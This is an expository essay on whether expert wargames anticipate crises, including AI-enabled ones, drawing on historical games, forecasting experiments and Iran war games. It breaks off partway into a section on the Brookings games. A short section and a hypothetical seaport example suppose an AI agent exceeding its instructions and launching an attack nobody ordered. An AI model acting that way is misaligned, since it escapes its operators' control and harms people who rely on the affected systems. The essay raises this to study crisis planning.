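# How well expert wargames anticipate crises involving AI

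## What a wargame is and what it means to anticipate a crisis

A wargame is a structured exercise in which people make decisions in an invented conflict and face the consequences. Prussian officers developed the modern form, Kriegsspiel, in the nineteenth century, using maps, dice and rules to train commanders for battle. Between the world wars the United States Navy repeatedly played out a Pacific war against Japan, and during the Cold War senior American officials took part in games about invented nuclear crises. Organisers have since applied the method to natural disasters, economic policy and crises involving artificial intelligence (AI). They typically give experienced officials, officers and analysts a problem, watch what they do, and draw lessons for policy. The people who design the games disagree about whether those lessons predict what real decision-makers will do.

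Scholars who use games as a research method define wargames more narrowly. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) distinguishes them from other ways of studying decisions. Its definition, quoted in *Article Review 157* (Tecott, 2022), has four parts: human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules that bind them, and outcomes that follow from their choices. This excludes computer simulations of combat, field exercises with real troops, and brainstorming sessions. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in a Hoover interview that her own definition "in no way corresponds" to how people have historically used the word. She discovered this when she began collecting old games for an archive. Some of the most famous, the Pentagon's Sigma games on Vietnam, have a preface stating that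 they are not wargames in the typical sense.

### How a game runs

Organisers start from a question, usually a sponsor's, and write a scenario around it. The scenario includes a "road to war", an account of how the parties reached the point where play begins. Players take roles, alone or in teams. By convention, Blue is the organisers' own side and Red is the adversary. A control group runs the game and plays all the other parties.

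Wargames are played in turns, called moves. In one Cold War game at Camp David, which ran for three straight days, the Red and Blue teams had four hours for each move. The 1964 Sigma games were slower and had two tiers. A working group of brigadier generals, colonels and senior civilians met daily for two weeks and sent recommendations to a smaller group of principals, including the national security adviser and the director of the CIA. After each move, the control team decided how much damage the bombing had done, how American opinion had shifted and whether North Vietnam had yielded, then gave the players a new situation.

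Adjudication is the procedure that settles what follows from the players' moves. It takes two broad forms, which Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, call active and passive control. Under active control, human controllers respond to the play as it happens. In the purest version, free Kriegsspiel, an umpire hears both plans and picks the winner using precedent, experience, debate and judgement (OpAnalytics, *Rules*). Under passive control, players work against a fixed set of rules, which may be run by a computer. An umpire can handle a move that nobody foresaw. Fixed rules treat every team alike and let outsiders check the result, but they cover only the moves the designer thought of.

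Adjudication can most easily go wrong without anyone noticing. Tecott, who teaches at the US Naval War College, warns that adjudicators often work in a hurry and out of sight, with their own teaching or research aims, and sometimes steer play where they want it to go. Players do notice when the result hurts their cause. Schneider recounts in the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play* that some who favoured strategic bombing in Vietnam complained that the Sigma controllers had judged it badly. More blatantly, facilitators at the Army War College early in the twentieth century restricted how players could use aircraft, so airpower hardly affected the outcome and opponents of investing in it gained new evidence.

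The problem is worse with AI. An adjudicator can look up a missile's range, but nobody has comparable tables for how often a new targeting system will mistake a ferry for a warship, or how quickly an AI attacker will get through a network. The adjudicator has to guess, so an apparent finding about AI may only reflect that guess. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), a report by a working group of experienced wargamers, suggests some partial remedies, including writing the rules down beforehand, having the sponsor approve them, and not letting the sponsor adjudicate or play on the Blue team.

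A game ends with a debrief in which players explain what they did and why, and analysts turn their notes into findings. *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, from the British armed forces' Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, schedules preliminary findings within 48 to 72 hours and a written report typically within two to four weeks. The surviving records vary a lot. Schneider points out that stenographers took verbatim notes in the 1960s, but most later records are polished summaries written for a sponsor, which probably omit remarks that would embarrass somebody.

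### Types of game

The British centre places its work on a scale from facilitated discussion through tabletop exercises to full adversarial wargames. The formats differ mainly in who, if anyone, plays an opponent who can counter the participants' moves.

In a **tabletop exercise**, participants take official roles and say how they would respond to a scripted crisis, while a facilitator leads the discussion. The script can move on regardless of their answers. Such an exercise is a good way to discover that two ministries each expect the other to act, or that nobody has the authority to disconnect a network. It is poor evidence about how an enemy would behave, because nobody plays the enemy.

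In a **two-sided game**, people play Red and make its decisions. Organisers can then watch a crisis develop as the two sides respond to each other. This can include inadvertent escalation, where a conflict grows more severe because one side sees the other's deliberate act as more threatening than it was meant to be. The main weakness is that American players are guessing what Chinese or Russian leaders would do. Perla and McGrady, both long-time analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, write that even expert military Red teams are "slaves to their own worldviews".

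Some organisers avoid this with a **1.5-sided game**, in which people play one side and the adversary follows a script. Every team then meets the same opponent, so organisers can compare what the teams do. But the organisers are then assuming how the adversary behaves. If the script has Red back down after a warning shot, replaying the game can't show whether a real Red would.

In **experimental games**, organisers run the same game many times and randomly vary a feature of the scenario, called a treatment, between groups to measure its effect. Schneider's International Crisis Wargame, on cyber weaknesses in the systems that control nuclear weapons, ran for three years with 580 players in about 115 teams. Its main finding was that cyber operations drive escalation less by spreading fear and uncertainty than by giving players confidence they shouldn't have. A single game cannot support a claim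 of that kind, however distinguished its players, because there is nothing to compare it with. But Tecott notes that design choices that isolate one factor can make the game less absorbing, and that a result from one way a war might start may not apply to another.

A **red-team exercise** has a narrower purpose. The red team, the people assigned to think and act as the adversary, looks for weaknesses in a plan or system. In computer security, they often do this by actually trying to break in. If they succeed, they have shown that a weakness exists, but not whether a real adversary would exploit it or what a government would do afterward.

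### Who counts as an expert, and why organisers want them

An expert player has professional experience with the kinds of decisions the game simulates, for instance in government, the armed forces or intelligence. Lawfare lists current or former policymakers, subject specialists and scholars as the usual participants in games that explore a policy problem.

The scientific reason to recruit experts, according to Lin-Greenberg and colleagues, is that elite players resemble actual decision-makers more closely than typical survey respondents do. Organisers also have reasons unrelated to accuracy. Downes-Martin and colleagues want players whom the decision-maker recognises as experts, because this helps persuade the decision-maker to heed the results. For a series of games on future military technology between 1995 and 2000, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment picked rising civilians and officers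 whom it expected to shape policy for decades. One was Robert Work, who became deputy secretary of defence and credited the games when he launched a strategy built on autonomy and unmanned systems.

In Schneider's experience, expertise matters in technical and tactical games but less as the questions become strategic, and many undergraduates then play much as senior practitioners do. Professional background can still affect play. In one of her games, NATO players understood the risks of striking an opponent's nuclear forces, while military officers in South America were more likely to strike them, and to do so early. One possible reason, she suggests, is that the officers in South America had not had fifty years of people talking about nuclear stability. Almost nobody has a career's worth of AI crises to draw on, so an expert in a game about AI is usually an expert in an older subject and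 reasons from it by analogy.

### Three kinds of AI-enabled crisis

An AI-enabled crisis is a military or security crisis in which AI systems do much of the sensing, targeting, attacking or advising, or cause the crisis themselves. Three kinds of AI-enabled crisis place quite different demands on a wargame.

The most familiar kind of AI crisis involves weapons and targeting. Software picks out targets, recommends strikes or steers a weapon, and commanders must decide how much to leave to the software and whether to keep using it after a mistake. Existing wargame formats handle this fairly well because both sides are still states with aims.

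In an AI-run cyberattack, an AI system does most of the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses in a network. Defenders struggle with the attack's speed and with attribution (establishing who or what carried it out). A tabletop exercise can test whether officials know whom to call, but it needs a capable red team or a very good script to convey how fast the attacker moves.

The third kind of crisis begins when an AI system acts outside its instructions and carries out an attack that nobody ordered. The trail may lead to a company or a careless user, and threats of retaliation have no obvious target. Wargames developed as contests against an enemy, and it's not clear who should play the enemy in this case. An organiser who gives the role to a hostile state is no longer simulating this kind of crisis.

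### Four things a game might anticipate

When people say a game "saw it coming" they may mean any of four things.

- **The event.** This is the boldest claim and usually the emptiest, because the organisers put the event into the scenario themselves. After members of Congress played a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in April 2023, one of them announced that the game "reaffirmed what we already know" about Xi Jinping's intentions. As Schneider (2023), in *What Wargames Really Reveal*, replied, it could have done nothing of the sort. A game can still anticipate where a conflict leads once it has begun, as the Sigma games did with the stalemate in Vietnam.
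- **The range of responses.** Here the question is which options players reach for and which never come up. Schneider reports that American players of every background open cautiously, with intelligence-gathering, covert action and perhaps a small cyber operation, to buy time. She calls it "the throat-clearing move".
- **The mechanism.** This is the reason behind the choices, such as the misplaced confidence in the cyber and nuclear game. A mechanism can hold in a crisis that looks nothing like the scenario, which makes it the most valuable thing to get right and the hardest to check.
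- **The institutional weak point.** A game may expose a missing authority, a shortage, or two plans that can't both work. Novelty matters in judging these. Think-tank games on Taiwan in 2022 concluded that the United States needed more munitions, but defence officials had been saying so for almost a decade.

### Do games predict?

Many practitioners say that wargames do not predict crises. In PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), Schneider says that wargames can explain why and how an outcome came about, but not what will happen in a crisis. Bae (2020), in *How Can Wargaming Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?*, grants that they may not predict the future but values them as preparation for it. Perla gives the fullest argument, in his paper for Downes-Martin and colleagues. He argues that a single game is an unreliable guide to the course of a real event because a replay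 may go entirely differently, though the game can still offer useful insight into what might matter. Even if repeated games keep ending the same way, someone has to show that the cause lies in the world rather than in the rules. Perla sums up his view as "Games do not predict—people do," meaning that players take insights from games and use them to make their own forecasts.

Tecott is not persuaded that wargames can't predict. She suggests that researchers who use games to identify what causes people's behaviour also get better at predicting it. She means probabilistic prediction, from well-designed games run many times. She seems right, and the practitioners half concede the point. In the same paper, Perla endorses McGrady's view that games come closer than other techniques to predicting how people will act, because players have to react instead of saying how they would. Schneider calls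 the Sigma games "games that predicted the future". It is still quite reasonable to say that one game can't tell anyone with confidence how a war will go.

Officials rarely use games that carefully. Mike Gallagher, the congressman who convened the Taiwan game, concluded from it that the United States had to "arm Taiwan to the teeth" while his committee was weighing a multibillion-dollar aid package. In 2020 the Pentagon publicised a normally secret game, with the defence secretary among the players, that ended with the conclusion that America needed a tactical nuclear option, just as supporters of those weapons were trying to secure funding. Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* says many senior leaders expect an "electronic oracle". Perla himself worries about the phrase "We proved that in the wargame." When a finding influences decisions about money or weapons, it needs checking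 even if the game's designer has warned that games don't predict.

### Scoring a finding

A simple way to check how well a wargame anticipated a crisis is to label each finding separately, using four labels. A **hit** is a finding recorded before the event that the event confirmed, and a **miss** is one that the event contradicted. An **omission** is something central to the event that the game left out. An **untested** finding is one that no event has yet confirmed or contradicted. Whole games don't get a score, because the same game can be right about ministers and wrong about the enemy. One event can't settle a finding about tendencies, so if most teams escalated and one real government did not, that is a mild miss.

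Only findings recorded before the event count, in a published report, a dated transcript or a data set. Without this rule nearly every game would look prescient afterwards, since players remember the remark that came true and forget the rest. The rule understates what some games anticipated, because many games are classified, and sanitised reports leave out things that players foresaw. Only the event reveals what was central, so the test for an omission is whether the scenario, rules and report written beforehand had any place for it. Perla and McGrady describe one common source of omissions, "the sanitary fantasy", in which designers leave out whatever would reflect badly on their own side, such as a weapon that fails or a colleague who misbehaves.

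In a hypothetical example, an institute gathers two dozen former officials in May for a game about an AI-run cyberattack on a seaport. In June it publishes three findings: ministers will wait more than a day for attribution before acting, the port's operator will shut its systems down at once, and the hostile state behind the attack will respond to sanctions with a second attack.

Suppose that in November an AI agent disables the cranes at a port, as in the game. The government waits two days for attribution, as the game predicted, so that finding is a hit. The operator keeps its systems running and unloads what it can by hand, which contradicts the game and counts as a miss. The agent turns out to belong to a logistics firm and to have exceeded its instructions. The game considered only hostile states, so this is an omission. Nobody imposes sanctions, so the finding about a second attack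 remains untested. A week later, a player tells a newspaper that her table discussed a runaway commercial agent over lunch. Even if it did, nobody wrote it down, so it still counts as an omission.

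## Games and experiments checked against real decisions

The seaport example assumes that somebody goes back after the event and checks, but hardly anybody does. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then at Victoria University of Wellington, did something close to it in the early 2000s, when he ran experiments to see whether people who act out a conflict make the same decisions as the people who were really in it. The experiments didn't involve AI, and only one of the conflicts was between states. But Green counted every result, including the wrong ones, so he could calculate a success rate, which wargaming otherwise almost entirely lacks.

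### Acting out real disputes

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six real conflicts whose outcomes he knew. They included a nurses' pay dispute, a steelmaker's quarrel over whether to buy new plant, and a protest by artists who wanted more money from the government. He chose cases that participants were unlikely to recognise. For each, he had descriptions of the situation and the roles, and a list of decisions the parties might have reached, which always included the real one.

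Some participants, mostly students, read the material and ticked the decision they thought most likely, a method Green calls unaided judgement. He also e-mailed the material to 558 game theorists, specialists in the mathematics of strategic choice, and 21 sent back forecasts. They had no time limit.

The role-players, again mostly students, each read a single role and adopted it before reading about the dispute. They met in groups with one player for each role. In the sessions that Green ran himself, they could hold private talks, call further meetings and improvise as long as they stayed in character. They continued until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour, then ticked the option that matched their group's decision. Green treated each group's decision as a forecast of the real one.

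On average across the six conflicts, 64% of the role-plays matched the real decision, compared with 37% of the game theorists' forecasts and 28% of the unaided guesses. Someone picking at random would have been right 27% of the time.

In one of the six cases behind those averages, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a product in dispute with consumers, but nobody played the consumers. Game theorists did better than role-players on that case, 84% to 76%. In *Assessing Game Theory*, Armstrong (2002) looked only at the cases where people with conflicting roles dealt with each other. On those, game theorists were right 28% of the time, no better than chance, and role-players 61%. Green adopted the exclusion in his later work. It makes sense, because the case for role-playing is that it captures interaction. But Armstrong argued for it after the results were in, and he had collected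 much of the role-playing data himself, so both sets of figures are worth considering.

Other critics suggested that Green had picked conflicts unsuited to game theory. He responded with three new cases, chosen to match the types of conflict that game theorists had tried to predict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined these with the five earlier cases that involved interaction. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts from each method.

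| Conflict | Chance | Unaided guesses | Game theorists | Role-plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel plant investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
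| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players did better in all eight conflicts. Eight is a small sample, but Green puts the probability of this result occurring by chance at about 4 in 1,000. Strictly speaking, he tested game theorists rather than game theory, because he had no evidence that any of them built a formal model.

Of the eight, the river dispute is the most like an ordinary wargame. By 1975 Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun filling the reservoir, which cut the flow into Iraq, a dry country that depended almost completely on the river. Both governments were military dictatorships aligned with the Soviet Union, and both were massing troops on the border. Iraq had threatened to bomb the dam. Saudi Arabia then called the two sides together. Green disguised the countries and offered three endings: Iraq declares war, Iraq bombs the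 dam, or Syria voluntarily releases more water.

On paper the dispute seems to be heading for war, and about half of the 35 unaided forecasts were for one of the violent endings. Six of the eight game theorists correctly predicted that Syria would release the water. Ten groups acted the dispute out, and nine of them ended with Syria releasing it. The game theorists were therefore wrong 25% of the time and the role-players 10%, so role-playing reduced the error by 60%. Green calculated this reduction for each conflict, and the average was 47%.

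The role-players may have done better because somebody had to sit across a table from the person threatening to bomb the dam, which made giving up some water seem more acceptable than it had on paper. This is a guess, since Green's figures show what the groups decided but not why. The answer counted as correct is also in some doubt. Green later asked five people to compare the listed options with the real outcomes, and most of them thought none of the three river options matched exactly. The "release" option implied that Iraq would get enough water for its needs, which the real agreement didn't promise.

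A single role-play was still wrong 38% of the time. When Green took the most common decision among all the groups that played each conflict, he was right in seven cases out of eight. The most common forecast among the game theorists was right in three. Running a game only once therefore uses the method at its weakest, however good the players are.

Most of the eight disputes were already over when the groups played them, so the four labels don't fit perfectly. But the players in the three new cases did not recognise them, and the one role-player who recognised the steel case couldn't remember how it ended. If their decisions count as forecasts, the pooled role-plays score seven hits and one miss, on the artists' protest. They could not score an omission, because the real outcome was always among the options. Organisers of a game about a future crisis can't be sure that their options include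 the real outcome. Green concedes that the options for six of the eight conflicts were compiled after the dispute was over, and he wanted more research on unresolved conflicts.

### What this means for expert players

People expect experts to be good at predicting decisions in conflicts. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics, police educators and professional conflict managers, how often each method would succeed. Respondents were told that chance would give 28%. Their median answers were 30% for novices' guesses, 40% for role-plays by novices and 50% for game theorists. The estimate for novices' guesses was about right, but the other two were badly wrong.

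Experience didn't help the game theorists either. Those with fewer than five years in the field were right 38% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. People who spent longer on a forecast were slightly less accurate.

Game theorists may be the wrong experts to ask, because they know about strategy rather than nursing or rivers. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, therefore compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, again on eight real conflicts. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that experts who used no formal method were right about one time in three, and that expertise did not appear to affect accuracy.

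Green compared students who role-played with experts who guessed, so his experiments don't show that wargame organisers should replace generals with undergraduates. To find out whether expertise helps inside a game, he would have needed many groups of experts who role-played, and he had two. Both role-played the nurses' dispute and consisted of union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Student groups typically finished in 45 minutes to an hour, but the two experienced groups had talked for an hour and a half without agreement when Green stopped them. He then asked what they thought would have happened, and both picked the real decision. That is encouraging, but two groups are too few to conclude much.

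Experts did help in one setting. Green and Armstrong asked them to recall similar past conflicts and base their forecasts on how those had ended. Those who could think of at least two cut their error by 39%, according to *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a release from INFORMS, the operations research society that published the 2007 study. This method would be hard to use in games about AI, because experts have hardly any AI crises to recall.

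Green's work is therefore good evidence for making people face an opponent, but it provides very little evidence about who those people should be.

### The Sigma games on Vietnam

In a 2002 article, Green describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity generator, role-played their competitors before the government split up the rest of the industry. The behaviour in the role-play differed so much from what they thought a sensible market would do that they dropped the forecast. One of them later told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

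The Joint War Games Agency, part of the Pentagon's Joint Staff, ran the Sigma games from 1962 to 1967. The two played in 1964 matter most, because President Johnson was then deciding whether to bomb North Vietnam and send in ground troops. The Hoover archive's entry for the agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) describes a game that ran from 6 to 9 April, with three teams of about fifteen players and free adjudication. The agency designed it to test the strategies the United States was considering. It ran the second game in September.

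*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) lists among the players the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Earle Wheeler and the air force general Curtis LeMay. John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, an under-secretary of state, left the games less confident in bombing. These men were among those who would advise Johnson on the real decision.

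In every game, the American team tried to make North Vietnam give in by bombing important targets and breaking its morale, and every time the bombing failed. The director of one 1964 game wrote that the North "could absorb any quantity of punishment" that South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids, and still keep up the pressure. Players on the 1962 Red team had already explained why. They aimed to win even if it took years, whereas the American side's aim "appeared to be not to lose". In the Hoover Institution interview, Schneider sums up the April 1964 result as a war of several years that would draw in more than 500,000 American soldiers.

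Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam early in 1965 and landed marines at Da Nang soon afterwards. American troop numbers passed 500,000 in 1968. The North did not give in, public support in the United States fell, and the last American combat troops left in 1973.

Several of the findings matched what happened in the war. American officials did turn to gradual bombing, it did not break the North, and a limited commitment did become a long and large one. The controllers' comment in 1966 that public opinion might weigh more heavily than the American team allowed also held up, though it was vaguer and came when the war was well under way. The war did not test LeMay's objection that the controllers had underrated airpower, because Johnson never ran the massive early campaign that LeMay wanted.

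The Hoover Institution also claims that the games correctly predicted the dates of the bombing campaign and the Da Nang landing. But the dates in the games may have been set by the control team rather than the players, and an exact match could also be luck. It seems wiser to leave the dates out when scoring the games' accuracy.

The expert players deserve only part of the credit for the correct predictions. The American team's players chose to bomb and behaved much as the administration later did. The conclusion that bombing wouldn't work came largely from the control team, which had to judge how much damage the North could stand. Schneider calls such judgements "best guesses" about things that nobody could model. The guesses were repeatedly right, but the same agency ran the whole series, so six years of similar results are less independent than they look.

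Officials who disliked the results made a similar objection at the time, saying that the controllers were guessing and might be wrong. McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the games gave too much weight to human emotion and too little to rational calculation of damage. Other officials used the games. In 1964 Ball wrote to the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, to ask why the government was contemplating air attacks on the North when a recent game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic".

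Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results ever got past McNamara to Johnson. In the historian H. R. McMaster's account, as Schneider reports it, the administration used the games to make the Joint Chiefs feel that they had a say. Schneider's own explanation is that McNamara already knew what he wanted to do by 1964, and a game is only one input among many for someone who has made up his mind. She contrasts this with the crisis games that the strategist Thomas Schelling ran at Camp David. Kennedy administration officials played those games before they held firm views, and recalled them during the real Berlin crisis.

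Accuracy and influence are therefore separate questions. The Sigma findings would be hits if every copy had stayed in a safe.

### Two games about Ukraine, and the date of the record

Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, staff at Marine Corps University ran a wargame of a Russian attack. James Lacey, Tim Barrick and Nathan Barrick described it in *The Wargame Before the War*, published in War on the Rocks on 2 March. In outline, the Russian side gained ground but did not win the quick victory that many people expected. The real invasion began in much the same way. Russian troops advanced on several fronts but failed to take Kyiv, and withdrew from the area about five weeks after invading.

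The game may have predicted this correctly, but the account came out six days into the war, when the Russian advance on Kyiv was already in trouble and the organisers could see which parts of their game deserved the most space. A write-up dated before the invasion would settle the matter, but the published article alone isn't enough to count the finding as a successful prediction. Because the game was about an opening campaign, it had little room for the years of attrition that followed, the scale of Western arms deliveries or the mass use of cheap drones. That was a reasonable limit for a study of the first phase, but it means the game did not foresee the war as a whole.

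Joseph Miranda's commercial game *Millennium Wars: Ukraine*, published in 2003, assumed that Russia would send perhaps 150,000 troops and that NATO would immediately match them. Curry (2020), in *Professional Wargaming*, used it to show how badly designers can misjudge a war. The fighting in 2014 mostly involved small units, along with drones and a struggle over international opinion on social media, so Curry calls the assumptions about scale "completely wrong". In 2022, after Curry wrote, Russia invaded with a force of roughly the size Miranda had imagined, though NATO sent no troops to fight it. The assumption about Russia was therefore wrong for 2014 but nearly right for 2022, while the assumption about NATO was wrong both times. A finding with no date can be matched to whichever later event fits it, which is one more reason to say beforehand which event would test it.

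### Errors in old professional games

John Curry, who teaches at Bath Spa University, has spent years finding and republishing the rules of old professional wargames through his History of Wargaming Project. He values the games for training and for getting decision-makers used to pressure, but he writes that, more often than not, professional games were flawed in much of their assessment of future conflict.

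Some of Curry's examples involve designers who disregarded available experience. British War Office rules of 1896 told umpires that a frontal cavalry charge on artillery would bring heavy losses but "should not be considered impracticable", four decades after the Charge of the Light Brigade. Popular naval rules of the same period left out the chance that one unlucky hit could destroy a large ship. At Jutland in 1916 the Royal Navy lost three capital ships that way, partly because crews had been storing explosive charges in corridors and leaving protective doors open. Curry thinks the designers knew about the risk, but nobody has established why they left it out.

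Curry's most telling case is the US Naval War College's interwar games about a war with Japan, which people usually cite as a triumph. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said afterwards that nothing in the war had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. Curry compared the college's 1936 rules with what happened. The rules were written for a decisive clash between battleships, with most gunnery by day, fleets under central control and aircraft in a minor role. They did not include convoys. In the war, air power dominated, many of the surface battles took place at night, commanders had to act on their own when torpedoes struck, and convoys were important. The Americans also didn't know until 1943 how far the Japanese Long Lance torpedo could travel.

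Nimitz was not entirely wrong. Curry warns against judging games by their rulebooks alone, because designers had to cover every kind of battle, including unlikely ones. Officers also replayed the war in so many forms that much of what later happened must have come up somewhere. But that is a weak sort of anticipation, because if players have tried nearly everything, nearly anything that happens will look familiar, and nobody could have used the games beforehand to tell which version was coming. The games were wrong about the battleship clash, the minor role for aircraft and the daylight gunnery. They also left out convoys and the torpedo, though Curry blames the intelligence services, not the game designers, for missing the torpedo.

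Curry also compared Cold War rulebooks with each other, which doesn't require data from a real war. The chance of a Soviet T-62 tank hitting and destroying a stationary British Chieftain from 750 metres was 96% in a British Army game, 69% and 50% in two others, and 6% in an American one. Turn lengths varied, so the figures are not perfectly comparable, but the British figure was for a single shot and the American one for thirty seconds of fighting. The figures can't all be right, and officers trained on different rules would have learned quite different things.

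Curry's claim about Soviet logistics is less secure. While playing a hobby game that tracked supplies, he noticed that Warsaw Pact forces didn't have enough lorries. A Soviet tank division needed about 1,073 tons of supplies a day to attack. It had 1,500 vehicles to carry them in 1980 but only 250 before 1973. He calculates that until the mid-1970s a Soviet invasion of western Europe would have run out of supplies within three days, and that the professional games he could examine had ignored this. This is a fair criticism of the games, but the war never happened, so neither his conclusion nor theirs has been tested. Most of the records are also lost or still secret, and his three-day figure comes from a model.

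Estimates of tank gunnery varied from 6% to 96%, even though armies can measure it on a firing range, so an adjudicator's guesses about AI systems deserve very little trust.

### Remembered successes

Sigma, the interwar naval games and the Marine Corps University game are famous because they seemed to come true. People rarely write articles about a game whose players expected something that didn't happen. Perla and McGrady admit that the record of success is "uneven". They contrast the Navy's games with one that the Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004. That game is remembered only because Hurricane Katrina struck the following year, and it did not seem to help the agency then.

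Wargames can appear to predict events through luck alone. Suppose organisers play 500 games in a decade, and each ends with one bold claim about the future that has a one in twenty chance of coming true by luck. About 25 of the claims will come true. If people remember only those, the literature will contain 25 apparent successes, even though none of the games showed foresight. Nobody knows the real figures, so readers cannot judge how much to trust the next game from a list of successes, however long.

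Gaps in the surviving records make it harder to check wargames against real decisions. Schneider's team cannot find the records of the 1963 Sigma game, which the Pentagon had scheduled for the day before the coup that killed South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem. Without them, we cannot judge the game's conclusions. Participants' memories are not a reliable substitute. The claim that Schelling's Berlin games were amazingly accurate comes from an interview that he and a colleague gave decades later.

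Schneider's other example of an ignored warning is Desert Crossing, a game General Anthony Zinni ran in the 1990s on what would follow an invasion of Iraq. He concluded that rebuilding the country would be very difficult and take a very long time. He was right, and planners overlooked the game before the 2003 invasion. But this example has the same problem as the previous one, because Schneider also says that other games make similar assessments and go unheeded, and nobody has checked how many of those were wrong.

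Curry's sample, by contrast, is biased toward failures. He looked for errors in games whose rules happened to survive, to counter overconfidence. His claim that games err "more often than not" may well be true, but a collection of mistakes can't show how common they are. He knows this, and calls for comprehensive studies comparing large samples of old games with what followed.

Green avoided selection bias by choosing his conflicts without knowing how the methods would compare on them, and then reporting every forecast. Historians of wargaming can't quite do that, but they can start from an event and gather every game about it that organisers published beforehand, whether or not the game is well remembered. This works only where enough organisers did publish, as several did over the years on a war with Iran.

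## Games on war with Iran and the war of 2026

American officials and analysts had been running wargames about a war with Iran for more than twenty years when the United States and Israel started one on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon keeps most of its games secret, but three Washington think tanks, the Brookings Institution, the Atlantic Council and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had published theirs. Iran had also fought a shorter war in June 2025, so most of the published findings can be checked against two wars. Findings that were right about one war were often wrong about the other.

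### What Iran did in the two wars

In June 2025 Israel attacked military targets in Iran, and the United States joined in to bomb nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel but did very little to the United States. It gave warning before launching missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that American forces use, according to War on the Rocks' chronology *What's Going On In Iran?* (2026). The war lasted twelve days. The Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf that carries about a fifth of the world's oil, stayed open throughout, according to Middle East Forum's *The Hormuz Crisis Was Hiding in Plain Sight*.

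In February 2026 American and Iranian negotiators held three rounds of indirect talks, the last ending on the 26th. Two days later the United States and Israel bombed nuclear and military sites across Iran. Their leaders called for regime change, and the first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

Iran replied the same day with missiles and drones against Israel and American bases. It also hit the Gulf Arab states, including economic and civilian targets. Ewers and Tabatabai (2026), in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, count attacks on all six Gulf countries that first day. Iranian forces began attacking ships in the strait, and most commercial traffic stopped. On 2 March Hizballah, the Lebanese armed movement that Iran supports, fired rockets at Israel, which answered with heavy bombing and a larger ground operation in Lebanon. On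 8 March Iran's Assembly of Experts chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April, and six days later the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge, the best-known game about a war of this kind, is also one of the oldest. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it in July and August 2002, with more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations and a mixture of live and computer-simulated forces. Blue had 350 people, and Red had 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. The scenario was set in 2007, and Red represented a country that most people took to be Iraq or Iran. According to War on the Rocks, Red's main aim was to keep its regime in power and reduce the American presence in the region.

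According to Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* (2026), Blue then issued an ultimatum that ended in a demand for unconditional surrender. Van Riper attacked first, with cruise missiles launched from land, merchant ships and aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. Within minutes he had sunk sixteen warships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers put the ships back in play, told Red to switch on its anti-aircraft radar so that Blue could target it, and forbade Red's troops to shoot at incoming aircraft, after which Van Riper stepped down.

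His own critique, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), quotes the plan for analysing the exercise, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the doctrine under test, rapid decisive operations. No result could have led the organisers to reject the doctrine. A researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested the critique in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, well before the war.

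Van Riper's game only partly matched what Iran did in 2026, so Just Security's contributor is too generous in concluding that he accurately predicted what an adversary in Iran's position would do. Van Riper struck first, whereas Iran waited until it was under attack, and American and Israeli forces destroyed most of its conventional navy before it could put to sea. The game was therefore wrong about the pre-emptive attack, and nobody has tested whether a swarm of boats and missiles could sink a carrier group. The game was right on two other points. Red's regime was still in power at the end, as Iran's is now. Van Riper also ran his forces through couriers, light signals and units that could act alone, and Iran's 31 provincial commands likewise had authority to launch without fresh orders. These matches are weaker evidence because Red was a composite, and a finding about "Iraq or Iran" could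 come true for either country.

### The Brookings games

Kenneth Pollack, who directed Middle East research at Brookings, ran much smaller games that were explicitly about Iran. *Osiraq Redux* (Pollack 2010) describes one held on 14 December 2009. About ten former senior officials played the American government, and two groups of about six American experts played Israel's cabinet and Iran's security council. Play began just after an Israeli air strike on Iran's nuclear programme. The control team made the strike as successful as it could imagine and decided that Israel had given Washington no warning.

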